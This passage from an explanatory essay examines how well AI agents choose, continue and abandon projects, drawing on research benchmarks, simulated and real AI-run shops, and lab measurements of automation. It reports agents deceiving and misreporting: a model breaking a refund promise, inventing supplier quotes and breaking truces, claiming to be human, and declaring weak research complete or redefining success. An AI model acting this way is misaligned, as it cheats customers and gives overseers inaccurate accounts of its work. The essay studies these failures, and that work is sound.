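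General models without this training scored only about 50%. That probably understates their ability, because an answer counted only if the model gave it in both orders. The trained system scored 63.6% on 35 ideas from the project by Si and colleagues. This test was small, but the results had not yet been published, so the system could not have memorised them.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. GPT-5 was right on 61.1% of the test pairs, and a small trained model was right on 77.1%.

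Under the normal distribution, the accuracy on pairs gives an estimate of $\rho$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

By this formula, 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, 64% to about 0.44 and 77% to about 0.75. These estimates are optimistic for an agent choosing a project. Mule and colleagues selected pairs whose results differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, which makes the better idea easier to identify. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the published results in its training data. Both studies defined the better idea as the one with the higher benchmark score, so neither tested whether the models could tell if a benchmark measured anything useful.

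The figures still suggest that a model can be a useful filter. At a correlation of 0.34, choosing the idea the model rates highest out of ten gains about half a standard deviation over choosing at random. The library would need something like the researchers' benchmarks, perhaps the records of other libraries that had tried reminders and waiting lists.

### Choosing how to reach a goal

Models have been tested more often on choosing how to do a job that somebody has already approved. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, includes 265 "manager" tasks worth a total of $264,500. Each task presents a real software problem and several freelancers' proposals for solving it, and the model has to pick the one the project adopted.

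In *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 picked the right proposal 44% of the time from the text alone and 47% when it could inspect the code. A much smaller model that Tan and colleagues trained on other such decisions reached 53%. Guessing would have given at most 27%. The trained model's accuracy fell from 74% with two proposals to 39% with six or more. GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, so current ones may do better.

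In these tasks, the correct answer is whichever proposal the manager chose. The manager could have been wrong, or several proposals might have worked equally well, and nobody built the rejected ones to find out. Tan and colleagues examined the reasons managers gave in 339 similar cases. The most common was risk, at 43%, and managers often preferred a small change they could easily check. In 29% of cases the main reason was that the proposal fixed the underlying cause, and in only 8% was it a better match with the product's design and users' expectations. A model could learn to make these choices well without learning much about which problems deserve attention, because someone had already offered money to solve each one.

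Picking a proposal does not necessarily produce a better program, either. In another experiment, three models each wrote proposals for 198 software tasks, and Tan and colleagues' trained model chose one per task for Gemini 3 Flash to follow. Gemini completed 92 tasks this way, compared with 96 without any proposals. It completed 110 when the trained model combined the best parts of the proposals into a new plan. For small repairs, combining proposals may be more useful than choosing one.

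Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed different Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

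The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. The researcher's choices were easy to improve on, because Anthropic had selected moments when they went badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming that figure applies to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds of researchers' choices went badly.

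The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. Chance could still account for some of the rise, because with 129 cases each percentage is uncertain by about nine points. The judge was also a Claude model, like those being tested. It usually preferred the researcher's answers in the second set, so it did not simply favour Claude's, but it may have applied some of the same standards for good research as Claude. Seeing the outcome helps the judge identify mistakes, but the outcome does not always reflect how sensible a step was. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led.

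Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this problem in *TasteVal* by running the experiments that the models chose. Each of the eight tasks has a fixed research problem and an automatic score. The model chooses an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. The model has 40 hours on one powerful processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

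Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with about 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. This is the strongest result so far for a model's choice of experiments. But the models received a score after each attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify with quick feedback. An agent can recover from a poor choice in such a task within hours, while the library might not discover until next year that it chose the wrong project.

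### Agents that rank their own ideas

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom. It gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent research papers and asked them to propose five small experiments inspired by each paper. The models worked alone and in teams. They predicted whether each experiment would reach a threshold they had set, and ranked each set of five by how much the experiments deserved to be run. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Three other AI model instances judged the results.

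The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. When the models ranked their own proposals, their first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the experiment the model had written down first. A model may start with the idea it would rank highest, in which case asking it to rank the list adds little.

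The models had read the code and searched for related work, but as far as Kanke could measure, they predicted their own results no more accurately than a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals.

Kanke ran every proposal, so his study can test choices that other studies miss. But it covers only seven papers from one field, and AI models decided which results were valuable. It also does not show that current agents lack judgement, because the larger models must have rejected many poor ideas before they wrote down five, and Kanke's rankings only measure how well they chose among those five.

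*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with the research that human communities later published. The agents found much the same literature and general directions, but seldom the specific approaches that people pursued. Proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker, rather than good ideas that people had overlooked. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the agents' main difficulty is deciding how to pursue a direction. Opus 5.5 did very well at choosing experiments in TasteVal, which seems to conflict with this conclusion. But agents in TasteVal could correct their approach after every result, while those in *IdeaTaste* had to propose one in advance.

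### Building everything and testing it

If agents can build software for a few pounds, the library might not need to choose well. It could have an agent build a rough version of every idea, try them all and keep the best. This would raise $\rho$, because a working program is better evidence than a description. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study noticed many faults only after somebody had carried out the ideas. Carrying out each idea took a researcher about 100 hours, whereas each experiment in Kanke's study had at most 45 minutes of processor time.

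Suppose the agent has a thousand ideas, and its judgments of their descriptions have a correlation of 0.2 with the ideas' actual value. If it builds the idea it rates highest, it gains an average of 0.65σ over picking at random. If it instead builds rough versions of its ten highest-rated ideas and chooses among them using tests that have a correlation of 0.6 with actual value, it gains about 1.4σ, roughly 0.5σ from the shortlist and 0.9σ from the tests. This is a strong argument for building rough versions of several ideas before choosing one.

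It is a weaker argument for building everything. If the agent builds and tests all thousand at the same correlation of 0.6, it gains 1.94σ, only about 0.5σ more than with the shortlist. At a σ of £1,000, the other 990 prototypes add about £500 in total, or 50p each. Building them all makes more sense if the library can keep every program that proves useful, or if one rare idea has most of the value. Otherwise, testing so many prototypes may not be worthwhile, even if each is very cheap.

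Testing whether a program helps its users can take far more resources than building it, because a working prototype is often not enough and the users have to try it. Kohavi's colleagues at Microsoft tested features they had already built, and two thirds of the features brought no measurable gain.

Users are a limited resource, especially for a library. Suppose that residents fail to turn up for 10% of bookings and that reminders would reduce this to 8%. A common rule of thumb for the number of bookings needed in each half of an A/B test is

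$$N \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the average rate of missed bookings and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. With $p = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.02$, each half needs nearly 3,300 bookings. At 100 bookings a week, the test would take about 15 months. The library could test several changes at once, but residents would then face reminders, a waiting list and a new booking page in the same week, and one change might alter the effect of another. An agent that can write a thousand programs overnight does not create any more bookings.

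Testing many ideas also produces more false successes. Suppose 100 of a thousand ideas would really help. A standard test that detects 80% of real gains and wrongly passes 2.5% of useless changes would pass 80 good ideas and about 22 useless ones. About 22% of the apparent successes would therefore be false, which is also GrowthBook's estimate for companies with a 10% success rate. At Microsoft's success rate of one in three, about 6% would be false. Better judgement about which ideas to test therefore makes the results more trustworthy and reduces the number of tests.

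Some effects take too long to appear in any practical test. Reminders might reduce missed bookings for a month and then stop working as residents learn to ignore them. Other effects involve too few people. If the accessible booking page would help a dozen blind residents, no A/B test at the library could detect the improvement in total bookings. The agent could instead build a prototype and invite those residents to try it. An afternoon's trial might show that they can book a room without telephoning, but the manager would still have to decide whether that matters more to the library than 300 extra room-hours a year.

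## Carrying a project on, judging it and dropping it

Suppose the library chooses text reminders, and the agent switches them on in January. All 20 tests pass, so a spec-following system would be finished, but a project-choosing system would still have most of its work to do. Residents will ask for messages in other languages, the text delivery company will raise its prices, and the library will periodically have to decide whether the reminders are worth keeping.

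To carry on a project, the agent needs a record of its decisions and the reasons for them. In March the manager cuts the knitting group's reminders from one a week to one a term because members have complained. If the agent saves the new setting without the reason, a later session may notice that this group differs from all the others and change the setting to match. The agent also has to stay in touch with users, since the knitters complained to the staff and the server log didn't record it. It needs a budget that covers upkeep as well as building, and a rule for stopping. It also has to report its own work accurately. If it reports that 400 reminders were sent, 400 telephones should have received one, and failed attempts should not be counted.

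### Memory between sessions

The simplest form of memory between sessions is a file of notes, such as the one Carlini had his compiler agents keep. An agent can also read the code written in earlier sessions. When a session outgrows the context window, many systems have the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction.

Notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time, and code shows what a program does but not what anyone asked for. Each time the model summarises its last summary, it loses a little more information. If each summary preserves an instruction with probability 0.95, the instruction survives 20 summaries with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. Storing the instruction's original wording in a file that the agent rereads avoids this loss, although the agent still has to follow the instruction.

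A gap in an agent's memory can affect its decisions months later. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written its own policy but no longer took it into account, and had to be reminded of the rules before dismissing the employee. Such an agent can treat two employees differently because the policy was in its context window on one day and not on another.

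More memory does not guarantee better decisions. In the AI Village, full memory files tended to keep agents on their old projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models kept notes on the lessons from a complex board game, but their play did not improve even after 30 attempts. The cleanest way to measure what memory contributes is to run the same agent with and without it. The benchmark PAST-Bench does this, according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026).

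### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had models run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an "Executive Team" about imminent collapse, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees after termination. It had decided to stop because of a false account of what had happened, and it then acted as if the business had closed.

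Vending-Bench 2 is longer and harder. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, each model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The benchmark also tests memory. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the context window holds 69,000 tokens (fragments of words), but the agent writes at least 60 million in a run, more than 800 times as many. The system removes older text automatically, so the agent has to rely on notes and reminders.

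TechFeed gives the result for Claude Opus 5, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives those for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The other two results come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 |
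| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Opus 5 earned roughly 18% of that. The estimate is not the result of a person running the machine for a year. *AutoVend* (2026) also tests agents on vending machines, in this case a network supplied from a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a conventional program that followed fixed rules for ordering stock.

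The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned the money, so a shop owner who looked only at the balance would prefer a dishonest agent that earned more, at least until customers found out. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it. In a competitive version of the benchmark, where agents can email one another and trade, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers and broke 11 truces with its competitors. It recognised that fixing prices could be illegal but later proposed similar arrangements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less.

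### Shops with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, run by Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, in which the shop expanded to New York and London and loss-making weeks became rare.

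Anthropic had given the agent a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also made the agent follow procedures, such as using its research tools to check the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic compares these procedures to institutional memory, and the comparison fits, because a checklist lets the agent apply the lesson of an old mistake in sessions that have no record of the mistake.

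A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

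By the second phase, the agents' worst mistakes came from believing what people told them. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such deals. After an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, the shopkeeper announced that a colleague named Mihir had been elected. People also had to stock the shelves and sort out disputes. Results improved partly because employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Futurism reports that in a similar experiment run by Wall Street Journal reporters, the agent started with $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

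Luna had a much larger budget. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave it $100,000, two employees, and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, prices and decor, but SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that it repeatedly ordered too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop does not sell.

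The shop had lost about $13,000 by April, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September SFGate article that found no customers and continuing losses. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which another agent runs, seems to have started better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that article covers only the first two weeks, which is too short a time to judge a café.

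### Changing the same software repeatedly

Tests can miss poor design until somebody has to change the program again, so *SWE-CI* (2026) evaluates agents on code that keeps evolving. Large changes are difficult for agents even when the existing code is good. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) had agents make all the changes between one release of a program and the next. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

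Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, isolated the effect of an agent's own earlier work. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python programs. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier code. Every task began in a new session, so only the code carried over. Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. In the results below, an attempt counts as a success only if the agent completed the new task and the code passed all the tests for earlier tasks.

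| Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agents' code worked, it was no harder to build on than the developers' code. But in about two thirds of cases it already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never repaired those failures. In one sequence, Claude Code wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, then reused it in the next task and failed that too. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' version.

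The 1.9% is partly excusable, because the tests were hidden and nobody told the agent in the new session what the earlier task had been. A record of past requests might have let it find the faults, which is a reason for the library's agent to keep the requests along with the code. The results also don't rule out a slower decline in quality, because half of the changes affected 17 lines or fewer and each sequence had only three changes. Carlini's compiler became fragile after two weeks of work by 16 agents. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and stronger models would probably leave fewer failures behind.

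### Two research projects

Failed tests and falling sales show an agent that something is wrong. Open-ended research often provides no such signal, so the agent has to judge for itself whether the project is going well. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model's predictions from tables of data have become less accurate because the data have changed.

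For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credit for experiments, and a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, debugged crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The researchers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

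The agents gave up their best ideas too easily. The one studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and tested it on traits that looked hand-picked. The other agent discarded six approaches to the detector within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and concluded that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The paper did offer a more general detector that beat existing ones on artificial data, but its accuracy score fell from 0.76 on that data to 0.60 on real data, where guessing scores 0.5.

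The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although each could have handed the question to a new agent with an empty context window. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it did not make a new contribution either, and it spent its budget too quickly, running out after just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

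Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of an acceptable paper. If that estimate was right, two independent attempts would both fail with probability $0.7^2 = 49\%$. The logs are more informative, because the same mistakes appeared in both projects and with a second model. They show that an agent can complete every technical step and still have no good answer to the question.

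The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the AI reviewers made similar criticisms. Newer models may do better, and so might the same model with clearer feedback. Anthropic's agents did much better on the problem of weak supervisors, where they received a score for every idea.

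### When to drop a project

An agent should continue a project only while the further benefit it expects exceeds the further cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{further}}] > C_{\text{further}}.$$

The cost of continuing includes the value of the best other use of the effort, but not anything the library has already spent. If it has spent $S$, continuing leaves it with $\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{further}}] - C_{\text{further}} - S$ and stopping leaves it with $-S$. Since $S$ appears in both, it cannot affect which is better.

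The reminders cost £2,000 to build. Suppose messages and repairs cost another £600 a year, and the manager values a freed room-hour at £5. The reminders are then worth keeping if they free at least 120 room-hours a year. The library hoped for 300, but after a 15-month test its best estimate is 60, worth £300 a year. It should switch the reminders off, regardless of the £2,000 already spent. If the estimate were 150 hours, it should keep them, because they would be worth £150 a year more than they cost to run. It still should never have built them, since that surplus would take more than 13 years to repay the £2,000.

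The agent may suggest one more improvement, such as sending the reminders two days ahead so that others can book the rooms that become free. Testing this for another 15 months would cost £475: £375 in running losses and £100 to make the change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it would raise the benefit to 300 hours, worth £900 a year after running costs. The expected gain over the following three years is $0.2 \times 3 \times £900 = £540$, so the test is just worth running. If it fails and the agent's next idea has only a 5% chance, the expected gain falls to £135 and the library should stop.

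An agent can always think of another improvement, so the decision depends on how honestly it estimates these chances. The evidence on this is discouraging. Kanke found that models predicted the results of their own experiments no better than a fresh copy did, and Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The library should write the threshold of 120 hours into the agent's mandate before the reminders start, when nobody has disappointing results to justify.

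Costs that nobody can avoid count as already spent. Luna's lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000 in rent over three years, or about $250 a day, and Luna calculated that the shop needs to take in about $500 a day to break even. If Andon Labs cannot end the lease or find another tenant, closing the shop would save wages and stock but not the rent, so the shop might be worth keeping open even at a loss. Andon Labs also runs it mainly to learn what agents can do and does not expect a profit. Under the rule, the company should close the shop when it no longer learns enough to justify the losses.

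An agent rewarded for completing projects has little reason to drop one when the remaining work would cost more than its expected benefit. If the agent receives a reward $R$ for finishing and nothing for dropping the project, and has a probability $p$ of finishing, it earns $pR$ on average by continuing. This is more than nothing however small $p$ is, unless the cost of the work is deducted from the agent's reward. Suppose a feature would be worth £1,500 to a library but needs another £500 of work and has a 10% chance of succeeding. The library should stop, because it would be spending £500 for an expected benefit of £150, but the agent's expected reward is still higher if it continues.

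An agent can also do better by changing what counts as finished. One agent that could not build a detector wrote a paper arguing that nobody could. It had been told to produce a paper and had no option to abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues say may have encouraged this. Agents also declared weak papers complete with money and time left. This is consistent with the same incentive, although Kirgis and colleagues attribute it to the agents' poor sense of what they can do in an hour. None of these experiments varied the reward, so the link between rewards and stopping is inferred from the incentives and has not been shown experimentally.

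Rewarding the agent for stopping would create the opposite problem, because it could earn the reward by abandoning anything difficult. The library could instead give the decision to someone who gains nothing from finishing the project. A second agent may not be independent enough, as Seymour Cash's generosity with refunds suggests. The manager could compare the bookings with the 120-hour threshold in an afternoon, if the figures she receives are accurate.

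## Who decides what to build at present

The library's manager decides whether to start or stop the reminders and leaves the code to the agent. Most people who use coding agents divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and Claude made the rest.

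### Decisions in coding sessions

In an analysis that Anthropic calls privacy-preserving, a model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. The model labelled each decision as planning or execution and credited it to Claude or to the user. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution covered which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run.

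Suppose the manager types, "Text people the day before their booking, but not if they've cancelled." She has made three planning decisions: to send texts, when to send them and whom to leave out. Claude then decides to look for due reminders every five minutes instead of setting a separate timer for each booking. This is also a planning decision because it concerns the approach, so the manager has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. Claude makes nearly all the execution decisions, such as where to put the code.

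In the example, the decision to send reminders and the decision to check for them every five minutes each count as one, although the second matters only because of the first. Claude's 30% could consist almost entirely of choices about method, so the 70% figure does not mean that Claude chose three projects in ten. People also usually make the most important choice before the session starts, when they open Claude Code with something in mind. Their share of decisions about which projects should exist is therefore probably well above 70%.

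The study left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Claude presumably makes more of the decisions in those, though somebody still has to set them up. Even in interactive sessions, people often let Claude do a lot on its own between messages. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each user message led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Actions per message rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

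Users who understood their problem got more work out of the agent with each message. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. An expert's message set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

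| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad type of occupation. Being a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a confirmed success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

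Some of the gap between novices and experts may come from how Anthropic measured it. Claude rated expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session went, and a user whose session goes badly has more occasions to be corrected, and so may be rated less expert. But the result is consistent with people supplying most of the plan, since a person who understands the problem should supply a better one. Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks, which would be a sign that models had begun to provide the judgement that users now bring.

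### Why tokens are a poor measure of influence

AI companies' own researchers use agents far more than most people do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

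OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to writing code, monitoring training runs and reporting results. High-level planning made up a "minimal fraction" of the tokens the agents wrote. OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The second statement is better evidence of who is in charge, because the share of tokens spent on planning is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose the library's agent writes 150 tokens recommending text reminders and then 300,000 tokens building them. Planning accounts for 0.05% of its output, but the agent would not have written the rest without the recommendation. If an agent instead writes a long strategy document that the manager never opens, planning takes up a large share of its tokens but has no influence.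 The measure can also miss planning that people do themselves, which may not generate any agent tokens.

An activity that makes up a small share of the total can also be growing. OpenAI's agents did more of every kind of research activity in August than in January. If the tokens spent on planning tripled while total output rose tenfold, planning's share would fall by 70%.

Counting decisions instead of tokens does not solve the problem. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Its few thousand employees could not have made nearly as many, so by this count the agents would be making almost all the decisions, but most of theirs must have been tiny, such as which file to open next.

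A more informative measure would be how often an agent's advice changes what people choose, and how much depends on the choice. The manager could write down the project she prefers before she reads the agent's list. If she regularly changes her mind afterwards, the agent has a large influence even though she makes every final decision. It may have some influence even if she never changes her mind, because after a few months she may stop thinking of projects that the agent wouldn't suggest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital. These measures would show how much work machines have taken over, but not who chose its direction.

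OpenAI's figures on interventions are easier to interpret. An automated classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So people often have to steer the agent while it carries out work they have already specified, and the need increases with the complexity of the task. A one-word reply counts the same as a complete change of plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much the person contributed to the success.

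### Automation levels

OpenAI took its categories from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into their tasks. Epoch found O\*NET's entries too broad for AI research, so it wrote its own list of more than 60 tasks in six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It also rated how far current systems automate each task. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the ratings automation levels.

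| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large parts of the task under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
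| AL5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on this scale. In August, 26% of the company's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3 itself. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

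At AL4, a library gives its agent a goal, such as reducing double bookings. The label for this level, "leads", is easy to misread. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the work as "driven by" Claude, but under Epoch's definition a person makes the request and approves the result, so an agent can lead a task without having any say in whether it was worth doing. AL5 comes closer to a free choice of project. Mint describes an AL5 system as one that would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

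The scale doesn't completely separate choosing from building, because deciding what to work on is one of Epoch's categories. An agent could be at AL4 on that task if it drew up the plan for next quarter and a manager approved it. The library's agent would reach AL5 on repairing the spreadsheet export if it needed no supervision, even though it hadn't chosen the task. A single percentage for all tasks therefore hides the most important distinction, between choosing work and carrying it out. A separate figure for the deciding category would show much more clearly whether Claude has begun to choose Anthropic's projects.

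Anthropic measured the levels by having Claude rate records of its internal work, including staff messages on the chat service Slack. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI carries a risk. The records may also underrepresent human decisions, because an agent's work is usually logged, while researchers can decide something over lunch without mentioning it on Slack.

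Separating AL3 from AL4 takes judgement, for example about whether an agent did "large chunks" of a task or "most" of it, and Epoch calls its own ratings subjective. At least 64% of the work is at AL3, so small differences in strictness noticeably change the share at AL4. If Claude wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the true share at AL4 would be closer to 20% than 26%. Errors of this size could not explain the whole rise from under 1%, unless the rater became much more lenient between February and August.

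An outside assessment by METR also found people in charge. Its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers attributed progress mainly to people working with AI help, not to fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who understands METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

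### How human decisions limit speed

If people keep some of the work, they limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose that people keep a share $d$ of the work, measured by the time it took before they had agents, and that agents do the rest $k$ times as fast. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes $d + (1-d)/k$, so the total gain in speed is

$$\frac{1}{d + \dfrac{1-d}{k}}.$$

If people keep a tenth of the work ($d = 0.1$) and agents do the rest 50 times as fast ($k = 50$), the whole job gets done $1/(0.1 + 0.018) \approx 8.5$ times as fast. However fast the agents become, this speedup cannot exceed $1/d$, which is 10. This is Amdahl's law, and the formula Brooks used in 1986 is the case where $k$ is infinite.

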